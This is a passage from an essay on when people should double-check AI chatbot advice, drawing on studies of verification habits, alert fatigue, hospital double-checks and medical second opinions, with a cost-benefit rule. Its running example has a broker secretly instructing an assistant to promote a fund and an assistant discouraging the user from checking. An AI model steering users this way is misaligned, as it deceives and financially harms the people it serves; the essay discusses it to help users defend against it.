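People also describe a reasonable way of choosing when to check. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews with people who use chatbots for news, found that they tend to check when an answer contradicts what they already believed or when the stakes are high. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found much the same, and quotes one participant who verifies only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Eleven percent said they did not verify at all.

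The first of these prompts gives little protection against steering. The saver asked because they didn't know which fund to buy, so a recommendation of Fund C doesn't contradict anything they believed. If a friend has already praised Fund C, the recommendation confirms what the saver believed.

Yazan and colleagues' experiment tests this more directly, because the chatbot was wrong half the time. Participants were no more likely to open an outside website when the answer was wrong than when it was right. Whether they did so depended far more on their habits than on the question. People did search more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, but that suspicion also led them to reject right answers. The questions were all trivia, such as which country has the most forest per person, so the experiment can't show whether people check more when they have something to lose.

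High stakes are a better reason to check, since the saver can tell that £10,000 is a lot of money without knowing anything about funds. But many people don't seem to check for this reason. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people surveyed said a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check. The UK AI Security Institute's trial found no reliable difference in how often people followed low-stakes and high-stakes advice, though most of that advice was sound.

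In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI source were more accurate overall, while visiting ordinary websites made no clear difference. However, the improvement was statistically significant only when the first chatbot had been right. A second AI seems to have helped people accept correct answers more than it helped them reject wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that chatbots tend to get wrong, so the second source may often have repeated the mistake. A fairer test of whether a second opinion counters steering would use questions where a hidden instruction shapes the first chatbot's answer.

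### Why people skip it

The obvious reason to skip the check is effort. To run it, the saver has to open another service, explain the £10,000, the thirty years and the credit-card debt again, and compare two answers, while accepting the first answer takes no work. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes people who get their news from chatbots and prefer their answers despite knowing they aren't perfect, so telling these people that chatbots make mistakes would give them no new information.

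Many people skip a check even when it takes only one click. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey, commissioned by a British publishers' association, in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. Publishers want those clicks, so they have a reason to publicise a low figure. But Yazan and colleagues observed something similar. Their chatbot had instructions to link to its sources in every answer, and those links made up only 1% of the ordinary pages that participants opened. People who wanted to check mostly searched for themselves.

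Some answers also give the impression that somebody has already checked them. Biswas and Lin found language invoking research, reports or experts in 31.9% of the assistant's messages, but a web address in only 1.33%. Their detector for such language was imprecise, and a corrected estimate is closer to 21%. The records also don't preserve every link users saw. Still, the assistant can easily add a phrase like "according to independent analysts", and a saver may well take it for evidence. CNTI's interviewees treated linked sources as an assurance of accuracy, which is unwise unless the reader opens them.

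A finished look may have the same effect. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its Claude models from one week in January. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Anthropic notes that these users may have tested the result elsewhere or been doing work where facts mattered less. If polish is the reason, a saver will question a neat ten-page investment plan less than a short reply in the chat.

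Trust also makes people less careful. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, employees who trusted AI more at work were less likely to engage critically with its output, while those who knew more about AI were more likely to. In the browsing experiment, people with high trust in chatbots opened fewer outside sources of both kinds. The researchers measured trust after the task, so the experience may have shaped the answers, but the result is consistent with the survey. After months of good recipes and correct spreadsheet formulas, the saver may trust the assistant enough to skip the check on Fund C, even though no broker earned a commission on the recipes or formulas.

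There is less evidence about time pressure. F-Secure argues that people under pressure skip verification even when they believe they should do it, but its poll didn't measure this. Gillespie and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.31) between strain at work and careless use of AI. Strain could have many causes besides deadlines, and careless use could add to the strain.

An assistant can also discourage a check, for instance by telling the saver it has already compared the charges and there is no need to look them up. Biswas and Lin's records offer only indirect evidence on whether this works. When an assistant suggested verifying something, users were somewhat more likely to ask for support or dispute the answer than to accept it. An assistant promoting Fund C can leave that suggestion out. Sounding certain did not clearly discourage checking, because users asked for evidence about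 as often after confident answers as after other answers, and disputed the confident ones slightly more.

A friendly tone may persuade people more than a confident one. Half of the participants in Yazan and colleagues' study used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis. They didn't check its answers significantly less often than the other participants did, but they agreed with wrong answers more often. The researchers also cite an experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was worse.

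All of these reasons are stronger when someone is being steered, because advice can steer people even when every fact in it is correct. In the book experiment, most people who talked to the promoting chatbot noticed no bias, so they had no particular reason to seek a second opinion.

### Buttons, pauses and defaults

Making the check easier is the mildest remedy. The search button in the browsing experiment removed nearly all the effort of switching. We can't tell how much it helped, because the experiment had no group without it, but 63 people still didn't use it. In the film-review experiments, too, only just over a third of participants ever pressed the button for another opinion.

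A stronger remedy is to make people stop and think. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", in which people had to either give their own answer first, wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. According to Biswas and Lin's summary, however, they also took more effort, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Later studies have not always found the benefit. In the AI Watchdog experiment, warnings that users could dismiss significantly reduced steering, but warnings that users had to answer in writing did not.

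A pause also can't supply information that the person lacks. Thirty seconds of reflection might remind the saver to look at the charges, but a saver who doesn't know that charges matter will reread the case for Fund C instead. The software would probably help more by using the pause to fetch the charges or put the blind question to another model.

Running the check by default requires nothing from the user, so it would reach people who don't suspect anything, and people like the 13% in the browsing experiment who never consulted any source or asked the chatbot a further question. Few people seem to set up safeguards on their own. In Anthropic's sample, users told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them in only 30% of conversations, counting every kind of instruction, not just requests to challenge their assumptions.

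If an assistant makes eight mistakes in 100 answers, the leading-model checker described earlier will catch about three of them and object to about three sound answers. A saver who runs it on a third of the answers, chosen no better than at random, will catch about one mistake and raise about one false alarm. Running it on every answer by default triples both numbers and the cost. The saver can do better than random selection only by picking out answers that are likely to be wrong, or that would be expensive if they were. Yazan and colleagues' participants could not tell which answers were likely to be wrong. Judging which mistakes would be expensive is much easier, and software can do it too.

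For example, a bank's app could run a check whenever a customer is about to send a large sum to a new investment account, without first asking whether the customer suspects anything. The assistant shouldn't decide when the check runs, because it could describe buying Fund C as a routine step. A deployer that gains from the sale shouldn't decide either. The broker who told the assistant to promote Fund C is unlikely to turn on a check that would expose that instruction, so a default check for steering has to come from the saver's phone, browser or bank.

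### What an automatic check can cost

Critics of automatic checks point out that people stop responding to warnings when they get too many. Hospitals have long seen this with prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, doses and overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient lowered acceptance further.

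But the same researchers found no sign that clinicians grew tired of a newly introduced alert over time. This suggests that the problem comes more from the number of warnings and how little each one adds than from people having seen them before. A monitor that interrupted as often as AI Watchdog did would be hard to tolerate for a year. An automatic checker could instead run on every important answer but interrupt the saver only when it finds a difference that matters financially.

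The other worry is that people take less care when they know something else is checking. The MIT Media Lab followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and images were genuine. They were 21 percent more accurate in sessions where a chatbot helped them, but over the month those who relied on AI to verify facts got worse at detecting misinformation without it, MIT News reported. The study was small and dealt with news, but the same could happen to a saver who always has a checker and never learns to compare fees. That saver would struggle to judge the advice when both models recommend Fund C.

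### Double-checking medicines in a hospital

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The check is supposed to be independent, meaning that the second nurse works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's result, just as a second AI model asked a blind question answers without seeing the assistant's advice. Researchers have observed how nurses do this check in practice.

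For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed nurses giving 5,140 doses to patients in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, but only 36 (1%) got an independent one. For 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and for the remaining 6.5%, the check was incomplete or did not happen.

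Under the rule, a second nurse usually took part but rarely checked independently. Where double-checking was compulsory, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence about how well independent checking would work.

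The optional checks gave a different result. Nurses chose to double-check about a quarter of the doses for which the rules didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. This is the best evidence here for letting people decide whether to check. Perhaps the nurses picked the doses that worried them and paid attention because they wanted an answer. But the checks weren't assigned at random, so careful nurses may just have checked more often and made fewer mistakes. Nurses also know medicines well, while the saver who needs help choosing a fund may not know which part of the advice to worry about.

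Software can keep a check independent more reliably than a hospital can. Two busy nurses will talk to each other, but a program can send the checker the saver's original question without the assistant's answer every time. However, the program can't make the saver look at the result as carefully as a nurse who has asked for help would. An automatic check should therefore leave the saver something small to do before the money is moved, such as opening the fund's own list of charges.

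## Which decisions justify the check

A bank's app that runs a check before every large transfer needs a threshold for "large", and so does a saver who decides case by case. The right threshold depends on how much time and money the check takes, how often it leads people to reject bad advice, and how often it leads them to reject good advice.

### What a check costs

The query itself costs little. Anthropic and OpenAI both have free plans, and a paid plan with a second company usually costs about $20 a month. Notebookcheck's 2026 price comparison lists ChatGPT Plus at $20 and Google AI Pro at $19.99, and Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan* lists Claude Pro at $20. Someone who subscribes only for second opinions and asks for ten a month pays $2 for each. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans for heavy users at $100 to $500 a month, but a question about three funds doesn't need one.

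A free checker may have a conflict of interest. eWeek's *AI Pricing Cheat Sheet* reports that ChatGPT's free and Go plans now show ads below answers in some markets. OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Go* that Plus and the more expensive plans would stay ad-free. The AI blogger Simon Willison has worried that ads might influence the answers, though OpenAI has said they won't. A saver who wants a checker with no stake in the choice has some reason to pay the $20 for Plus.

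Automated checks cost money for each query. Wachowiak and colleagues spent about $700 on their 16,212 simulated conversations, not counting preliminary tests and side experiments. That is roughly four cents per conversation, including the cost of the model that played the user.

A check usually costs more in time than in query fees. Finding the charges, writing the question and comparing the answers might take the saver fifteen minutes, worth $5 to someone who values an hour at $20. Ten such checks a day would take two and a half hours. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a study of the extra work that AI tools create for their users, notes that researchers have paid little attention to how the work of routine verification adds up.

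Checking also takes progressively more work as it becomes more thorough. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of when to hand work to an AI, assumes that early checking catches the obvious errors and that deeper checking requires recalculation, outside sources or an expert. One of its example cost functions is *s* + *s*²/2, where *s* runs from 0 for no checking to 1 for the most thorough. Going from 0.5 to 1 takes 40% more work than going from 0 to 0.5.

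A saver who gives the checker a credit-card statement also gives another company a record of their spending. The checker needs only the balance and the interest rate, so the saver can type in those two numbers instead. A medical history is harder to trim, because the patient may not know which details matter. A checker that runs on the user's own device would avoid sharing either record with another company.

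A query delays the decision by minutes, but it may lead to an appointment with a specialist, which can take weeks to get. A false alarm can also make people abandon good advice. No bill includes that loss, but it was large enough to matter in the experiments with monitors and film reviews.

### A rule for weighing them

Suppose a person will follow the assistant's recommendation unless a check changes their mind. This table uses invented values to show how the calculation works.

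| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the advice is bad | 2% |
| *d* | Chance that the check makes the person drop bad advice | 0.4 |
| *L* | Loss avoided by dropping bad advice | $10,000 |
| *f* | Chance that the check makes the person drop good advice | 0.1 |
| *H* | Loss from dropping good advice | $200 |
| *c* | Time and money spent on the check | $5 |

The check prevents a loss only if the advice is bad and the person drops it, so its average benefit is *pdL*. It causes a loss if the advice is good and the person drops it anyway, which costs (1 − *p*)*fH* on average. The person pays *c* every time. The check is therefore worth running when

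*pdL* > (1 − *p*)*fH* + *c*.

With the invented values, the benefit is 0.02 × 0.4 × $10,000 = $80. False alarms cost 0.98 × 0.1 × $200 = $19.60 and the check itself costs $5, so the net gain is about $55. With the other values unchanged, the check breaks even when *L* is about $3,075. For a person who would pay $20 to keep the information private, *c* rises to $25 and the break-even loss rises to $5,575.

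The values of *d* and *f* are close to the 35 and 8.6 points that Wachowiak and colleagues measured for their monitor. For honest mistakes, *d* also can't be higher than the share of the assistant's errors that the checker catches. That share is smaller when the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

*L* depends on what the person does instead. Over thirty years, a saver who drops Fund C gains almost £12,000 by switching to Fund A but only about £8,200 by switching to Fund B. The rule also gives every dollar the same weight, but someone whose entire savings are $10,000 should give losing it all more weight than the formula does. The rule leaves out one possible benefit, which is that a second opinion in favour of good advice may persuade someone who would otherwise have rejected it.

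### Why an objection should not settle the matter

With the same invented values, 200 of 10,000 recommendations are bad, and the check makes people drop 80 of the bad ones. It also makes them drop 980 of the 9,800 good ones. So only 80 of the 1,060 dropped recommendations, about 7.5%, were bad. The check still pays in this example because dropping good advice costs $200 and following bad advice costs $10,000.

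The check stops paying when those two losses are closer together. Even a free check pays only if *pdL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*fH*, so *H* must be less than *pd*/((1 − *p*)*f*) times *L*. Here that fraction is 0.008/0.098, or about 8%, and if *H* is a larger share of *L* than that, the check never pays, however high the stakes. Suppose bad advice about a house purchase would cost the buyer $100,000 and giving up a sound purchase would cost $10,000. The benefit of checking is $800 and the false alarms cost $980, so the buyer loses $185 on average, including the cost of the check itself. Doubling both amounts increases the loss.

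The buyer can avoid this by treating an objection as a reason to look something up. Suppose that in the original example, each objection leads to half an hour of reading the relevant documents, at a cost of $10, and that this saves four-fifths of the good recommendations people would have dropped, without bringing back any of the bad ones. Then *f* falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The extra reading costs about $1 per check on average, because most checks produce no objection, and the net gain rises from $55 to about $70. About 29% of the abandoned recommendations are now bad, and the check stays worthwhile until *H* exceeds 41% of *L*. These numbers are invented too, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on them much, because looking something up costs little compared with giving up sound advice.

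### Misjudging the risk

The saver has to guess *p* for a particular answer, and someone who trusts the assistant too much will guess low. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) presents a mathematical model of the time people spend checking AI work, in which a worker should stop checking when the chance of error is below a threshold. A worker who underestimates that chance may stop when it is still well above the threshold.

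The rule here has a threshold as well. Solving it for *p* gives

*p* = (*fH* + *c*)/(*dL* + *fH*),

which is about 0.6% with the invented values. A saver who believes the risk is 0.5% when it is really 2% will skip the check and give up an average gain of $55. A saver who makes the opposite mistake, believing 2% when the truth is 0.5%, will run the check and lose about $5. This fits the advice in *Counting the Bandages* to "be wrong in the paranoid direction", at least while *H* is small. If dropping good advice is expensive, too much suspicion is expensive as well.

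Better assistants may reduce undetected mistakes less than one would hope. *Counting the Bandages* predicts that people who judge the error rate correctly will check a better model less, so the same share of mistakes will get through until the error rate falls below the threshold. If that is right, a more accurate assistant mainly saves time, while answers that are easier to verify both save time and let fewer mistakes through. These predictions are about workers, so they may not apply to a saver making a single decision.

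A conflict of interest should greatly raise the saver's estimate of *p*. If the broker supplied the assistant and the saver puts *p* at 20% instead of 2%, the check breaks even at a loss of about $260, and half of the abandoned recommendations are bad. The saver can make this adjustment without detecting any steering, as long as they know who earns money from the choice.

### Second opinions in medicine

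Researchers have measured how often medical second opinions change the diagnosis. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) looked at 286 patients whom primary care providers referred to a specialist centre, and compared each patient's diagnosis at referral with the final diagnosis there. The final diagnosis was the same in 12% of cases, more precise in 66% and distinctly different in 21%.

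Mayo Clinic, where the study took place, announced that as many as 88% of patients who come for a second opinion leave with a new or refined diagnosis. That figure is correct, but it counts both wrong diagnoses and vague ones that the specialists narrowed down. The patients also came by referral, and doctors often refer patients because their cases are puzzling.

Reviews of patient-requested second opinions find fewer outright changes. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) covers 33 studies. In those that included a range of conditions, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%. According to *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, earlier studies in that field found a new diagnosis in about 10% of patients, compared with 2% to 60% across specialties. In *Patient-driven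 second opinions in oncology*, Jahanzeb (2026) reviewed 60 publications on cancer and found changes in diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in up to 69% of cases, but considered the rates too varied for firm conclusions.

None of these percentages is a sensible value of *p* for an ordinary chatbot answer, because people seek a second medical opinion when the illness is serious or something already seems wrong. The rate also depends on who requests the opinion. In one study Jahanzeb cites, of 684 men with prostate cancer, the diagnosis changed in 41.4% of cases when a urologist made the request and 25.0% when the patient did. The urologists may have been better at recognising doubtful cases, or they may have sent the more complicated ones.

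A changed answer may also be no better than the original. Lipitz-Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology*, asked specialists to judge 120 cases at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The specialists expected the second opinion to improve the outcome for 42 patients, worsen it for two and make no difference for 76. In half of the 42, the second opinion reduced the extent of surgery or removed the need for it. One of the two harmed patients received chemotherapy that the specialists considered inferior. The other patient's treatment didn't change, but the tumour bled during the delay and the patient needed a transfusion.

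Of the 43 treatment changes that the reviewers expected to matter, they judged 42 (about 98%) to be for the better, compared with 7.5% in the invented example. Many of the original plans had room for improvement, and the specialists had full records and could order new tests, whereas a chatbot has only what the patient types. The reviewers also worked at the hospital that gave the second opinions, and they judged expected outcomes rather than actual ones, so the true balance may be less favourable.

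Human checkers share some weaknesses with AI ones. Jahanzeb describes interviews in which Dutch cancer doctors admitted leaving out minor disagreements to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. In an American survey about prostate cancer, recommendations for surgery rose from 71% at the first opinion to 91% at the second, including for low-risk disease. A second urologist may share the first one's preference for operating.

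Removing that preference seems to help. Antonioli, Malheiro and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-effectiveness of a second opinion program on spine surgeries*, studied 1,088 patients in São Paulo whose surgeons had recommended an operation. A doctor who was not a spine surgeon, and who gained nothing from either choice, examined them first. The programme recommended treatment without surgery or injections for 60.8%. The researchers estimated that it saved $6,705 per patient and that about eight more patients in every 100 reported a worthwhile improvement in quality of life after two years. However, they had to use other patients who had similar operations to estimate what would have happened without the second opinion. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a research review, concludes that second opinions may reduce operations and costs but that the studies are poorly designed.

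Such advice costs much more than a chatbot. Cleveland Clinic charges patients in the United States $1,690 for a specialist's written report, or $1,990 with a video appointment, and insurance does not usually cover it. The report typically arrives about two weeks after a first call with a nurse, according to the Cleveland Clinic guide to second opinions. The clinic advertises that 67% of these opinions recommend a change, but it has a financial interest in selling them. *Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions* reports that preparing a second opinion at a German cancer centre took a median of 225 minutes.

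A second opinion can lead to further costs. In the Mayo Clinic study, care in the first 30 days cost significantly more for patients whose diagnosis changed completely, though these may have been the hardest cases. Greenfield and colleagues found no study of whether second opinions that patients request are worth their cost, and none that examined unintended consequences.

The rule gives a rough idea of when to pay. These estimates generously assume that a specialist would lead the patient to drop bad advice 80% of the time and would raise no false alarms. If the chance of bad advice is 2%, a $1,690 report breaks even when the loss from following that advice is about $106,000. If the chance is 21%, the share of diagnoses completely changed at Mayo Clinic, the break-even loss is about $10,000.

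A cheaper arrangement is to use an AI checker first and pay the specialist only if it flags a problem. With the earlier values of *d* and *f*, and a 2% chance of bad advice, this costs an average of about $184 per decision. But it catches only 32% of the bad advice, because the checker misses most of it and those cases never reach the specialist. Going straight to the specialist becomes the better choice once the potential loss reaches about $157,000 if the chance of bad advice is 2%, or about $14,000 if it is 21%. For a patient with a doubtful diagnosis and a major operation ahead, it is better to see another doctor without relying on a chatbot to decide whether that's needed.

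### Sorting everyday decisions

Most people won't estimate six numbers before they act, but they can usually tell how much they might lose, whether they could undo the decision, who gains from it and how long they have to decide. They should also ask whether a document or a qualified person would settle the question better than another model.

| Decision | Worst likely loss | Better source | Use for a checker |
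|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a restaurant | A poor meal | Recent reviews | None |
| Taking a medicine | Serious harm | The leaflet or a pharmacist | Preparing questions |
| Buying a fund | Thousands of pounds | The fund's own documents | Finding out what to look up |
| Granting access to files | Private data that nobody can take back | The list of files the task needs | Automatic warning |
| Medical emergency | Death or disability | Emergency services | None |

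Suppose a bad restaurant meal wastes $40. If the assistant's advice has a 2% chance of being bad, checking it is worth 32 cents but takes $5 worth of time. Even if half the assistant's suggestions were bad, the check would barely be worth that time. A diner with a severe nut allergy faces a much bigger loss, but the restaurant's kitchen, unlike a chatbot, knows what is in the food.

Someone who skips a dose of medicine they need because a checker objected may be harmed as seriously as someone who takes the wrong dose. If the two harms are equal, the check is worthwhile only when more than a fifth of the recommendations are bad, much as with the monitor. The patient should ask a pharmacist about any objection before changing anything. Agreement between the models doesn't replace reading the leaflet, since both may lack the same fact about the patient's kidneys or other medicines.

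The case for checking advice about which fund to buy is weaker than the £12,000 loss makes it seem, because that loss arrives in thirty years and, at 5% growth, is worth about £2,700 today. A false alarm that moved the saver from Fund A to Fund B would cost about £840 in today's money, or 31% of the loss the check is supposed to prevent. With a 2% chance of bad advice, the earlier values of *d* and *f*, and £5 of time, the saver would lose an average of £65 by running the check and following its result. If the broker supplied the assistant and the chance of bad advice is 20%, the saver would instead gain an average of about £147.

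Reading the funds' charges works in both cases. If fifteen minutes reading the documents always exposed Fund C and never caused a false alarm, it would gain the saver about £50 even if the chance of bad advice were only 2%. A checker is still useful to a saver who doesn't know that charges matter, hasn't heard of Fund D, or hasn't thought about the credit-card debt. The saver can also sell the fund later, and would have lost only about £110 if they noticed the mistake after a year. But a saver who was steered into the fund may have no reason to look for thirty years.

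File permissions suit an automatic check better than any other decision in the table. A false alarm in the monitor experiment took participants perhaps a minute, since they could share a few files instead of the folder. If the chance of a harmful request is 1%, the loss is $2,000 and a false alarm costs $2, a four-cent check with a *d* of 0.4 would gain about $7 each time, even if the monitor led people to refuse 30% of legitimate requests. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often people should confirm an AI agent's steps, and measures losses only in time. It suggests that future work explore compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. Opening a whole home folder would be a sensible place for one, because a user who later withdraws the permission can't recover what the assistant has already copied.

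In an emergency, the delay may do more harm than the check could prevent. Stanford Children's *Online Second Opinion Frequently Asked Questions* advises against seeking a second opinion during a medical emergency or when a patient needs immediate guidance on treatment. The same applies to asking a second chatbot. If an assistant tells someone with a sudden, terrible headache to lie down in a dark room, that person should call emergency services without asking another model first.

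But the deadline may come from the assistant itself. If the broker's chatbot warns that the offer on Fund C ends tonight, the saver loses little by waiting and can check the fund's documents for both the deadline and the charges.
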